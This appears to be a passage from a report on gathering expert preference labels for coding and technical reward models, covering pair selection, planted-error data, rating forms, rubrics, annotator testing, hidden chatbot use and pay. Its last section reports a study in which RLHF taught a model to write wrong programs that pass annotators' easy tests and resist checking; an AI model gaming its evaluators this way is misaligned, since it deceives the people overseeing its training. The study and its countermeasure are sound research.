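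The responses in a pair should be close in quality but differ in substance. Two median functions that differ only in a variable name are equally good, but g is almost zero and the reward model learns almost nothing from the label. A better pair would be two correct functions, one that sorts the list itself and one that calls Python's statistics module, because the choice between them shows what programmers value.

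PILAF is designed to produce pairs of answers that are both close and different. For half the prompts, both answers come from the policy as usual. For the other half, one answer comes from a version of the policy moved further from its starting model, and the other from a version moved closer to it. Generation takes one and a half times as much compute, but each pair needs the same number of labels. In an experiment with repeated rounds of DPO, PILAF matched the final reward of the methods it was compared with after about 40% less training, and so needed fewer labels.

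Feng and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model and conversational prompts, with a reward model in place of human annotators. This simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, which makes its disagreements on close pairs informative. Real specialists take longer to judge close pairs and make more mistakes when they report a slight preference, so the saving for a coding project could be much smaller than 40%.

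### Planting errors in good answers

Planting errors in answers, such as the bugs in part of the *Themis* data, is an easy way to produce close pairs. ByteDance Seed decided against this method, reporting that such pairs often generalise poorly because the reward model learns to tell edited answers from original ones. The three studies it cites all tested POVID, a set of about 17,000 pairs in which GPT-4V added false details to good answers about images.

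| Study | Accuracy on held-out POVID pairs | Lowest accuracy on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* | 99% | 24% |
| *Painting with Words* | 99.5% | 30.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 100.0% | 47.8% |

The reward models in the first two studies had their lowest accuracy on RLHF-V, where they did much worse than chance. In POVID the edited answer is always the worse one, but in RLHF-V people had corrected a model's answers, so the edited answer is the better one. A reward model that has learned to prefer unedited text will therefore be right almost every time on POVID and usually wrong on RLHF-V. Training on RLHF-V alone produced the opposite failure, with 12% accuracy on POVID in the first study, even though people had written the RLHF-V corrections.

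Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found more direct evidence of a shortcut. They trained a reward model on POVID without the images, and it still picked the right answer 99.5% of the time. The planted errors often added details unrelated to the question, which the reward model could detect from the text alone. Balancing the lengths of the two answers barely reduced this effect. The other two datasets had the same weakness, with accuracies of about 85% without images and 87% with them, so shortcuts also occur without planted errors. The POVID shortcut differed in how badly it transferred.

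In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, the policy's answers collapsed when it was trained with a reward model built on POVID. Training was stable with a reward model built on 80,000 ranked sets of ordinary model answers, although that dataset was also larger and more varied. Planted errors worked better with DPO. On 5,000 prompts, replacing the rejected answers with damaged copies of the preferred ones raised the score on open-ended visual questions from 83.1 to 86.7, but lowered the score on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning from 43.2 to 38.0. Seed's warning therefore applies mainly to reward models.

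Three studies of one image dataset are not enough to draw a conclusion about code. Planted bugs have the advantage that running the program can confirm the damage is real. *Themis* also mixes them with commits, in which the edited version is the better one, so a reward model couldn't do well across its training data just by preferring unedited code. It could still learn patterns typical of the model that planted the bugs. Any project that uses planted bugs should also test its reward model on bugs that language models made by accident. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the reward model has learned a shortcut.

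ByteDance Seed instead samples several answers to a question with a known solution and ranks them automatically. Correct answers in the requested format come first, then wrong answers in that format, then wrong answers in the wrong format. Where a test or answer key exists, this is better than planting errors because the errors are the model's own. For the pairs that go to specialists, the evidence favours mixing the policy's own answers with those of other strong models.

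### What annotators record

HelpSteer3-Preference annotators first rate each response from 1 to 5 on five axes, then choose between the two. Wang and colleagues set the following order of priority for the choice:

| Axis | What the rating describes | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall helpfulness | How well the response serves the user, all things considered | Should agree with the choice and determine its strength |
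| 2. Correctness and completeness | Mistakes, missing information and unmet requests | Following instructions and factual accuracy count most |
| 3. Coherence and clarity | Consistency, relevance, readability and layout | The clearer answer generally wins if the axes above are level |
| 4. Verbosity | From succinct to wordy | Breaks ties only |
| 5. Complexity of language | From a child's vocabulary to an expert's | Breaks ties only |

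The last two ratings are descriptions, not grades, since a good answer can be short or long. An answer that is too short to include something important loses points for completeness, and one padded with irrelevant detail loses points for clarity.

Annotators rate either response 1 or response 2 as slightly better, better or much better, which gives six options. The strength of the preference should match the gap between the two helpfulness ratings, with at most 1 point for "slightly better", 1 or 2 for "better", and 2 or more for "much better". There is no option for a tie, so if the responses seem equal, annotators rate the shorter one slightly better. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", is for pairs in which both responses have a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2 and choosing a winner would be pointless.

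Annotators weigh mistakes by their effect rather than count them. The guidelines give the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. An answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets only the team wrong. By the same reasoning, a program with two misspelled comments is better than one with a single bug in its main calculation.

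Annotators write a reason of 10 to 50 words for each choice. They also explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response. These explanations take time to write, but they let a reviewer see whether an annotator chose the correct program because it was correct or because it looked tidy.

For code, annotators also assess whether a program has enough comments to be readable and whether it follows an established coding style, for which the team cites Google's style guides. The published guidelines don't rank these two points among the other priorities. They fit most naturally under clarity, but one annotator might treat a missing comment as a small flaw and another as an incomplete answer. A project that copies the form should specify their priority in writing, because the instruction can influence what the trained model writes.

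ByteDance Seed uses a different form, on which annotators compare several answers at once on a five-point scale. They also mark specific problems and pick the answer that would need the least editing to fix. This last question suits code because programmers can often estimate how much work a fix would take more easily than they can judge overall quality. The team's latest reward model proposes a ranking before the annotators start, which saves time but may lead annotators to repeat the model's mistakes.

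### One pair under three forms

Suppose a user asks for a median function and gets two responses. Response 1 is correct but has no comments. Response 2 has a clear description at the top and a comment on every step. It works for every list of odd length, but for lists of even length it averages the wrong two values, each one place too far along. It returns 3.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where the median is 2.5, and it crashes on a list of two numbers.

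Under the HelpSteer3-Preference rules, an annotator who finds the bug might give response 1 a helpfulness of 4, taking a point off for the missing comments, and response 2 a helpfulness of 2. The 2-point gap permits "much better", and the rule for comparing a correct answer with one that has a major mistake calls for it. A more lenient annotator, impressed that the second function works for half of all lists, might give response 2 a 3 and choose "better". If the form records only correctness, response 1 wins. If it has separate criteria, response 1 is much better on correctness and response 2 is better on readability.

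| What the annotator finds | HelpSteer3 rules | Correctness alone | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bug | Response 1 much better | Response 1 | Correctness: response 1; readability: response 2 |
| No bug, after testing only odd lengths | Response 2 better | No difference | Correctness: no difference; readability: response 2 |

In the second row, an annotator who misses the bug will think both functions are correct and response 2 is significantly clearer, so under the HelpSteer3 rules they should choose "better" for response 2. If the developers scale the loss by preference strength, this mistaken label has twice the weight of a slight preference and pushes the reward model towards preferring commented code that doesn't work. On the form with separate criteria, missing the bug makes the correctness label wrong, but the readability label is still valid.

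Separate labels also have a drawback. Unlike an overall choice, they don't record which response in a pair a specialist thinks the user should get.

### Overall choices, separate criteria and rubrics

A rubric takes the idea of separate criteria further. It is a list of requirements, usually weighted, that someone writes for one prompt, and annotators or a model then check each response against it. A response's score is the weight of the requirements it meets divided by the total. A programmer might write this rubric for the median request:

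| Requirement | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for lists of odd length | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Correct for lists of even length | 3 | Yes | No |
| Leaves the original list unchanged | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Comments explain the even-length case | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 7/8 = 0.875 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these checks imply a preference, here for response 1, while the preference alone wouldn't show which requirements each response met. Developers can also change the weights later without new labels. Raising the weight of the comments to 4 would make response 2 win by 8/11 to 7/11, which is a good reason to keep that weight lower. However, the implied preference reflects only what the rubric lists. A specialist might prefer response 1 by a wider margin because response 2's function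 crashes, but this rubric doesn't distinguish a crash from a wrong number.

Keeping criteria separate helped in *Painting with Words*, which trained one reward model to favour accurate image descriptions and another to favour detailed ones. A 7-billion-parameter policy started at 65.3 on open-ended visual questions. Rewarding accuracy alone raised its score to 67.3, rewarding detail alone lowered it to 46.2, and rewarding the sum of the two raised it to 76.0. A criterion that does harm by itself can still help when combined with another, which is a reason to record readability separately but never to train on it alone.

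*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that its rubric-based judge agreed with preference labels more often than strong scalar reward models did on four benchmarks, including RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The result supports the whole system rather than rubrics alone, because the judge is also a capable language model that can reason about the answers. The team had refined its general rubric on a separate set of preferences, so the rubric itself depended on comparisons.

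*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, found that using one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt, because the generic list missed particular requirements and common mistakes. The same criticism applies to fixed axes like those of HelpSteer3-Preference, although the overall choice there can take account of whatever the axes miss. Language models wrote the rubrics in the study, and these matched human preferences better when the models had reference answers to work from.

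Without such help, a model's rubric can make judgements less accurate, as happened in *C2* (2026) when a generative reward model followed rubrics it had written itself. *CDRRM* (2026) describes earlier machine-written rubrics as often too coarse and full of overlapping requirements. Overlap distorts the score. For example, a rubric with one line for even-length lists and another for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 would penalise response 2 twice for the same bug.

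Rubrics written by people have gaps too. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) started with human-written rubrics and added requirements during training, drawn from comparisons between pairs of responses. This raised scores by up to 8 percentage points over the human-written rubrics alone on three tests, including one of difficult science questions. A fixed rubric may omit a mistake that its writer didn't expect, or go out of date as the policy learns to satisfy it. Comparing two answers reveals such omissions, so the finding favours using both rubrics and pairwise comparisons.

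Cost is also a reason to combine rubrics with pair labels. At the $60 an hour assumed for the sample budget, a rubric that takes a specialist half an hour costs $30, the same as two pair labels. It can be used to score any number of later answers to that prompt, including answers from a stronger policy, but a person or a model still has to check every requirement. The rubric applies only to that prompt, whereas a reward model trained on pairs can score answers to new ones.

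On a sensible form for most technical projects, raters would therefore choose the better response overall and indicate how strongly they prefer it, judge whether each response is correct, separately choose the more readable one, and give a short reason. Specialists could write full rubrics for the prompts likely to be reused most often, and revise a rubric whenever its score contradicts a rater's overall choice.

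## Recruiting and testing annotators

In the median example, missing one bug is enough to reverse a label. An annotator's ability to find bugs depends partly on training, so projects that collect technical labels restrict who can join, test applicants and keep checking annotators' work after admitting them.

### What expertise adds

The best-known measurement of scientific expertise comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not lead to the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had a PhD in the question's field, or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, despite spending over half an hour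 on average with unrestricted access to the web.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. A project should therefore send hard physics questions to physicists rather than to people with other science degrees who can search the web. It should also collect more than one label for each of these questions, since even specialists got about a third of them wrong.

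Expertise probably matters less on ordinary prompts than GPQA suggests, because its question writers tried to write questions that non-experts would get wrong. Annotators also have an easier task in one respect, because they compare two worked solutions, and a contradiction between the two can reveal an error.

An applicant with a chatbot could now pass a science test like GPQA without knowing any science. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. By September 2026 the best model scored 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which no longer adds new models because the scores are so high.

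The closest comparison of experts and crowd workers on preference labels uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs. Two crowd workers and two experts judged every pair, and *ResponseRank* (2025) defines the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because these are the easier pairs. The two experts disagreed on half the pairs in the whole dataset.

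The choice of annotators changes many labels, but MultiPref has no answer key to show which group was right. *Style Over Substance* (2023) used answers with known errors. Crowd workers rated short answers containing several major factual errors almost as accurate as short correct ones, with Elo scores of 955 and 963. An eight-point gap means the correct answer would win only about 51% of comparisons. Experts caught more of the errors, though not all.

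Neither study isolates code, mathematics or science. Comparing annotators in those fields requires a dataset that records who gave each label, and few do. Jha also found that three language-model judges agreed with the crowd about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. If technical pairs show the same pattern, model labels will be a better substitute for crowd labels than for specialist labels.

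### Admission rules and the people they admit

About 1,000 crowd workers, all based in the United States, labelled the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, recruited the annotators for the General, STEM and Code subsets. STEM annotators needed a degree and Code annotators needed software engineering experience, but these requirements don't guarantee that an annotator knows the subject of a particular prompt. For example, a web developer may never have written any Rust.

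*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt, required annotators to have a computer science degree and a background in software engineering, and to pass a test. Applicants from Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, compared eight pairs of programs and marked which program had more comments, was more modular or needed more computation. Only those with a perfect score could continue. The test took 15 minutes at €28 an hour, so it cost €7 per applicant, and someone guessing had a 1 in 256 chance of passing. It suited this study, in which annotators chose between two working programs, but it wouldn't show whether an applicant can find a bug.

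Students are a cheaper source of labels. For *LLaMa-SciQ* (Allard, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2024), 300 students used a chatbot to produce a better and a slightly worse answer to questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, then ranked the two. The team got the better answer by telling the chatbot to reread the question, and the worse one by asking for a very brief explanation. These instructions largely determined the ranking before any student read the answers, so a reward model trained on the pairs might mainly learn that short explanations are bad.

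Admission rules and recruitment channels also affect where annotators live. The Code subset of HelpSteer3-Preference differs sharply from STEM, while STEM is almost identical to General:

| Country or territory | Code annotators | STEM annotators | General annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.3% | 58.9% | 57.3% |
| India | 19.9% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Egypt | 15.4% | None | Under 0.05% |
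| Canada | 6.8% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Palestinian territories | 4.7% | None | None |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 17.0% | 16.9% |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together account for 86.1% of STEM annotators but only 35.5% of Code annotators. These are shares of people, and the shares of labels may differ if some annotators labeled much more than others.

Where annotators live could influence their judgements of style, such as how many comments a program needs, but not whether a function returns the correct median. Programmers who read English as a second language might prefer simpler explanations, and local employers and universities may teach different conventions. In mathematics, annotators might favour the notation and methods they learned at school. The difference in location also complicates comparisons between the subsets. If a reward model trained on Code gives higher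 scores to longer comments than one trained on STEM does, the cause could be the annotators rather than the subject. To find out, a project would need people from several countries to label the same pairs.

### How many test items are enough

Suppose an admission test has 20 pairs with known answers and a pass mark of 17. An applicant who judges each pair correctly with probability a passes with probability

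P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 17 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 20. An applicant who is 90% accurate passes about 87% of the time, and one who is 75% accurate about 23% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other tests. Its last two columns show what share of the people who pass are 90% accurate, if all the other applicants are 75% accurate.

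| Items | Pass mark | 90% accurate: chance of passing | 75% accurate: chance of passing | Strong share of those who pass, if half the applicants are strong | The same, if one in ten is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 43% | 10% | 81% | 32% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 23% | 79% | 30% |
| 40 | 34 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 51% |
| 60 | 51 | 93% | 5% | 95% | 70% |
| 100 | 85 | 96% | 1% | 99% | 91% |

Doubling the test from 20 to 40 items cuts the weaker applicants' chance of passing by more than half and slightly raises the stronger applicants' chance. Raising the pass mark to 18 out of 20 lowers the weaker applicants' chance by a similar amount, to 9%, but also rejects about a third of the stronger ones. The Darmstadt rule, which requires a perfect score on eight items, would reject most people who are 90% accurate. It is reasonable only because its questions were easy for programmers, and someone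 who gets 99% of such questions right passes 92% of the time.

The last column shows why a project needs degree or work requirements as well as a test. If only one applicant in ten is strong, most people who pass the 20-item test are weak. Using requirements to raise the share of strong applicants to half helps more than tripling the length of the test.

Long tests are expensive when each item takes a specialist 15 minutes. At $60 an hour, a 20-item test costs $300 per applicant and a 40-item test costs $600. A project can instead admit people after a short test and hide control items, which are pairs with known answers, among their paid work. These items add evidence about each person over time and can reveal a decline in effort that an entrance test would miss.

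Control items work best when each annotator labels many pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five labels for each of its 40,476 comparisons, or about 19 to 32 labels per annotator. If one pair in 20 were a control item, the average annotator would see one or two, which is too few to judge anyone. The Darmstadt study had 73 annotators and each labelled about 89 or 176 pairs, so the same proportion would give them four to nine control items each. A smaller pool is easier to monitor but represents a narrower range of preferences. Checking annotators against each other doesn't require known answers, but it can penalise an expert who sees a problem that the others missed.

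### Annotators who secretly use language models

Wang and colleagues let annotators search the web but banned language models, and both companies that supplied annotators took measures to enforce the ban. The Skywork project, by contrast, gave its annotators language models and got much better training data. Hidden use of language models is a greater problem than permitted use, because researchers think they are collecting independent human judgements. If three annotators paste the same pair into the same chatbot, the researchers will count its opinion as three separate judgements.

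Even when annotators use a language model openly, their labels move towards the model's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) showed suggestions from language models to some of its 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Those annotators adopted many of the suggestions, and the overall distribution of labels shifted towards the model's. They felt more confident but worked no faster.

Estimates of how often people secretly use models come mostly from surveys and writing tasks. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They logged copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI. These checks flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdsourcing platform. The researchers could not confirm who had used a model.

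In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of language-model use. This figure doesn't measure what share of the answers came from models.

Neither study covers specialists labelling code. Specialists may risk more by breaking the rules, since they can lose well-paid work. But their tasks take longer and current models do them well, so the temptation to use one is also greater. Their rate could be above or below the 8% on Prolific.

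Simple countermeasures have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked a separate group of 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and the checks flagged none of them, though with so few people the drop from four could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Speed is also an unreliable sign of model use. Suspected users in the drone survey took longer than the others, with a median of ten minutes against six, although most of the 44 researchers who had seen signs of model use listed unusually fast work as one of those signs.

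For code, copying is weak evidence of cheating, because a careful annotator copies each program into an editor to run it. Pasting text into the box where annotators explain their choices is more suspicious. The Darmstadt team compared a sample of these explanations with answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. They also looked for mechanical clicking, such as regular switching between the two sides.

A bare choice between two responses contains no writing style to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a test for such labels. The project first has a language model label the pairs, then groups together those on which the model made the same choice. Within a group, it calculates

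score = agreement with a colleague on the same pair − agreement with that colleague across different pairs

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs where the model chose response 1, that response is better in 80, and honest specialists judge each pair correctly 80% of the time. Two honest specialists agree on the same pair 68% of the time. Someone who copies the model always chooses response 1 and also agrees with an honest specialist 68% of the time, so ordinary agreement doesn't distinguish the two. When the choices compared come from different pairs, two honest specialists match only about 56% of the time, while the copier still matches a specialist 68% of the time. Subtracting the different-pair rate from the same-pair rate gives the honest specialist a score of about 0.12 and the copier a score of 0.

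The method works best if the project's model resembles the one that annotators copy. It can catch someone who copies the model on some or all pairs, but may miss someone who studies each pair before deciding whether to follow the model. Zhang and colleagues tested it with simulated cheaters on two sets of subjective labels. If the model is right about every technical pair, an honest specialist who is also always right scores 0, just as a copier does. Control items that popular chatbots get wrong would help to distinguish specialists from copiers, but the project would have to replace these items as models improve.

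### The market for specialist labels

On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* listed 350 open roles, typically paying $35 to $140 an hour, with a median of $60. At the median, a label that takes 15 minutes costs $15 before any platform fee, the same as in the sample budget. The site is a job board that earns commission on some referrals, and its figures are advertised rates, not actual earnings.

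Pay depends heavily on the field and the platform. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24 for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Easier judgements also cost less. The Darmstadt annotators only had to say which working program they preferred, so they could rate about 90 pairs an hour. They earned €14 an hour, or roughly €0.16 per label.

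Annotation work has shifted from general raters to professionals. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) attributes the shift to worries that progress would stall. Models trained on general raters' scores sounded clever but remained unreliable, except in software, where programs can be tested automatically. For other work, AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed standards for a good answer, much like the rubrics described earlier, and have spent billions of dollars on this.

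Mercor is one of the main beneficiaries. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers abroad, and it turned to training data after AI developers kept asking for experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients, and investors valued the company at $10 billion in 2025. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Across the industry, the people who train AI models include professionals facing layoffs, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

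Annotation work can pay a high hourly rate and still be unsteady. 凤凰网 describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost content marketing work to AI. She joined Mercor after an interview with an AI system. The job required a background check and monitoring software on her computer, and managers never told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor later cancelled it. She accepted another offer on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes' notice, and rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

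In statements reported by Wang and colleagues, the companies describe how they protect annotators. Scale AI says that it sets pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs, and that workers can report concerns anonymously. Translated, which supplied the Multilingual annotators, says that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and that it limits new sign-ups so that people don't compete for too little work. Limiting sign-ups could also improve the labels. People who expect a project to disappear have a reason to work while exhausted, and those who stay longer complete enough control items for a project to judge their accuracy.

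## How annotators judge a code response

Even a well-qualified annotator will mislabel code if they judge it by its appearance. A careful annotator works out what the request requires, reads both programs, runs them, tries unusual inputs, weighs qualities such as readability and security, and records a choice with a reason.

### One judgement, step by step

The two median functions used to compare rating forms show what each step adds. Response 1 is correct but has no comments, while response 2 is fully commented but wrong for lists of even length.

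Before looking at either answer, the annotator reads the request and writes down what a correct function should return for a few input lists. Without these expected results, they can only compare the answers with each other and may not notice a requirement that both ignore.

Next they read the programs, which can reveal problems that don't show in the output. A function might reorder the user's list or contain a stored answer for the one example in the request. Reading takes time. Wang and colleagues report that responses in the Code subset of HelpSteer3-Preference average about 2,100 characters, and the conversations before them average about 3,300.

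The annotator then runs both functions on the same inputs:

| Input | Correct result | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4, 10 | 7 | 7 | Crashes |
| Empty list | Not specified | Crashes | Crashes |

Only the third and fourth lists distinguish the two functions. Both functions fail on the empty list, which the request doesn't mention, so that list doesn't help to choose between them.

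Choosing inputs well helps more than trying more of them. If a bug affects 10% of the inputs an annotator might try, three random inputs will all miss it 73% of the time, and ten will all miss it 35% of the time. Someone who tries only lists of odd length will never find the bug in response 2. Better choices are the shortest possible list, a list of even length, and lists with repeated values or negative numbers, because programmers often handle these cases wrongly.

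Two working programs can still differ in readability, speed and security. An annotator who doesn't consider these qualities may rate the two as equal, or approve a program that gives the right output but lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer.

Finally, the annotator records a choice and a reason. "Response 2 returns 3.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4 and crashes on two numbers" is a useful reason because a reviewer can check it in under a minute. A reason like "Response 1 is more accurate" is less useful because the annotator could have written it without running any code.

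### Running both programs before the vote

Some projects run the code as part of the comparison. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where visitors ask for a program and two anonymous models answer. The site extracts the code, installs any libraries it needs and runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. Visitors see the resulting web pages, games, charts or text side by side, along with any error messages. They can click through the results, edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one response, a tie or "both bad", and can also vote separately on criteria such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability.

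The site shows nothing until both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running. Otherwise visitors might favour whichever answer appeared first.

The site opened in February 2025 with ten models and collected 14,123 conversations in five months, from more than 500 internet addresses. Visitors received free access to the models instead of pay. The team also recruited 15 experienced volunteers, who followed detailed guidelines. It then dropped conversations with fewer than two turns or no code run, which left 4,731 usable votes. Web design accounted for 36.1% of the requests, problem solving for 22.8% and games for 16.0%. Running the code is especially helpful for web pages and games, because it is hard to picture a page from its source code.

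To check the votes, Zhuo and colleagues gave a random 470 of these sessions to two programmers with more than five years' experience. Each had to run all the code, interact with the results and vote within ten minutes, without seeing the original vote. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the original votes matched the programmers' votes about as often as the two programmers' votes matched each other. The disagreements came mainly from pairs in which both programs ran but handled inputs or errors differently, so the preference depended on what each person tried.

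This is good evidence that the votes are consistent, but it doesn't show how much running the code improved them. Measuring that would require a second group who voted after only reading the same programs. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct when they couldn't run it. The Skywork result on tools doesn't isolate the effect of running code either, because those annotators also had search engines and language models.

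The votes also cover only small programs, because the site instructs its models to put everything in a single file that runs without further setup. These programs are much simpler than most professional code.

### Giving execution results to model judges

Zhuo and colleagues turned the votes into BigCodeReward, a benchmark that measures how often a language model picks the same outcome as the human voter. The model chooses response A, response B or a tie. It judges each pair once from the code alone and once with the execution results added, which can include text output, error messages and a screenshot.

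| Judge model | Code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Execution results raised the accuracy of 13 of the 15 models tested and lowered it for the two InternVL3 models. Those two improved only on problem solving, where results are more often plain text. The larger one rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem solving but fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design. The screenshots, rather than execution results in general, may therefore have lowered the two models' accuracy.

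These 2025 results are about model judges, and they don't measure how running code affects people's judgments. The judges saw only a screenshot of each program as it first opened, so they couldn't tell, for example, that a button did nothing. The voters could run and use the programs, so part of the gain may come from giving the judge some of the information behind the votes it has to match.

### Time, confidence and accuracy by criterion

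In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at Amazon measured how well programmers judge code when the right answer is known. They recruited 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair of programs, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers used test results to determine which program was correct, a count of processor instructions to determine which was faster, and a static analyser to determine which was secure.

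| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Average time per developer | 6.8 minutes | About 9 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Judgements made with "very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Pairs called equal | 19% | 11% | 74% |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Accuracy when the developers chose a winner | 93% | 78% | 87% |

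The last row follows from the two above it and changes how the security result should be read. The developers seldom picked the insecure program. In most pairs they saw no difference, although the analyser had detected a flaw in one of the programs. The 87% is based on only about 54 pairs, but it suggests that a project should ask directly about security and send those questions to people trained to find such flaws.

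A form without a tie option would hide this problem. Fixing a security flaw often means adding a check, which makes the program longer. HelpSteer3-Preference instructs annotators to prefer the shorter response when two seem equal, so a developer who misses the flaw would then choose the insecure program.

Developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. None reported low confidence in judging correctness, efficiency or security, and they were more often very confident about security than about efficiency, although they scored 15 points lower on security. Their notes suggest that correctness was easier to judge because they could test it by hand, whereas efficiency and security required specialist knowledge.

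Across all the tasks, developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, and 1% of the judgements took more than 26 minutes. Three developers therefore needed a total of 23.4 minutes per pair, which Liu and colleagues priced at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. At the $60 an hour assumed for the sample budget, the same work would cost $23.40. Most of the correctness problems were short exercises, so real programs would take longer.

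The study also found that comments can distort judgements of correctness. When two small preference models had trained without comments, adding comments to the programs lowered their accuracy on correctness from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. The developers were not tested for this effect because they judged correctness with the comments removed. But the median example carries the same risk, and a project could reduce it by hiding comments until annotators have decided which program works.

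### Programs that pass the annotator's own tests

Running code reveals an error only if the annotator tries an input that triggers it, and training the model can make that less likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct answers.

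The problems came from a set of programming challenges with an average of 34 tests each. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward was a stand-in for human approval and did not come from a reward model trained on preference labels. It predicted the students' judgements (correlation 0.59) almost as well as one person's judgement predicted another's (0.63).

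After training, the model solved hardly any more problems, but the students approved its programs more often. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its programs that students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

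Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test a student tried, while wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but students easily found its error.

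The experiment was small, and its reward imitated one particular weakness of hurried checking. But the same study found a similar effect with a reward model trained on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. When people had three minutes to check answers about a long passage, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

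If annotators always try the same easy inputs, the reward model learns to accept programs that work on those inputs, and the policy learns to write such programs. The next batch of labels will then contain more wrong programs that annotators approve, and the cycle repeats. A project can break this cycle by adding tests that annotators don't choose and changing them between batches.

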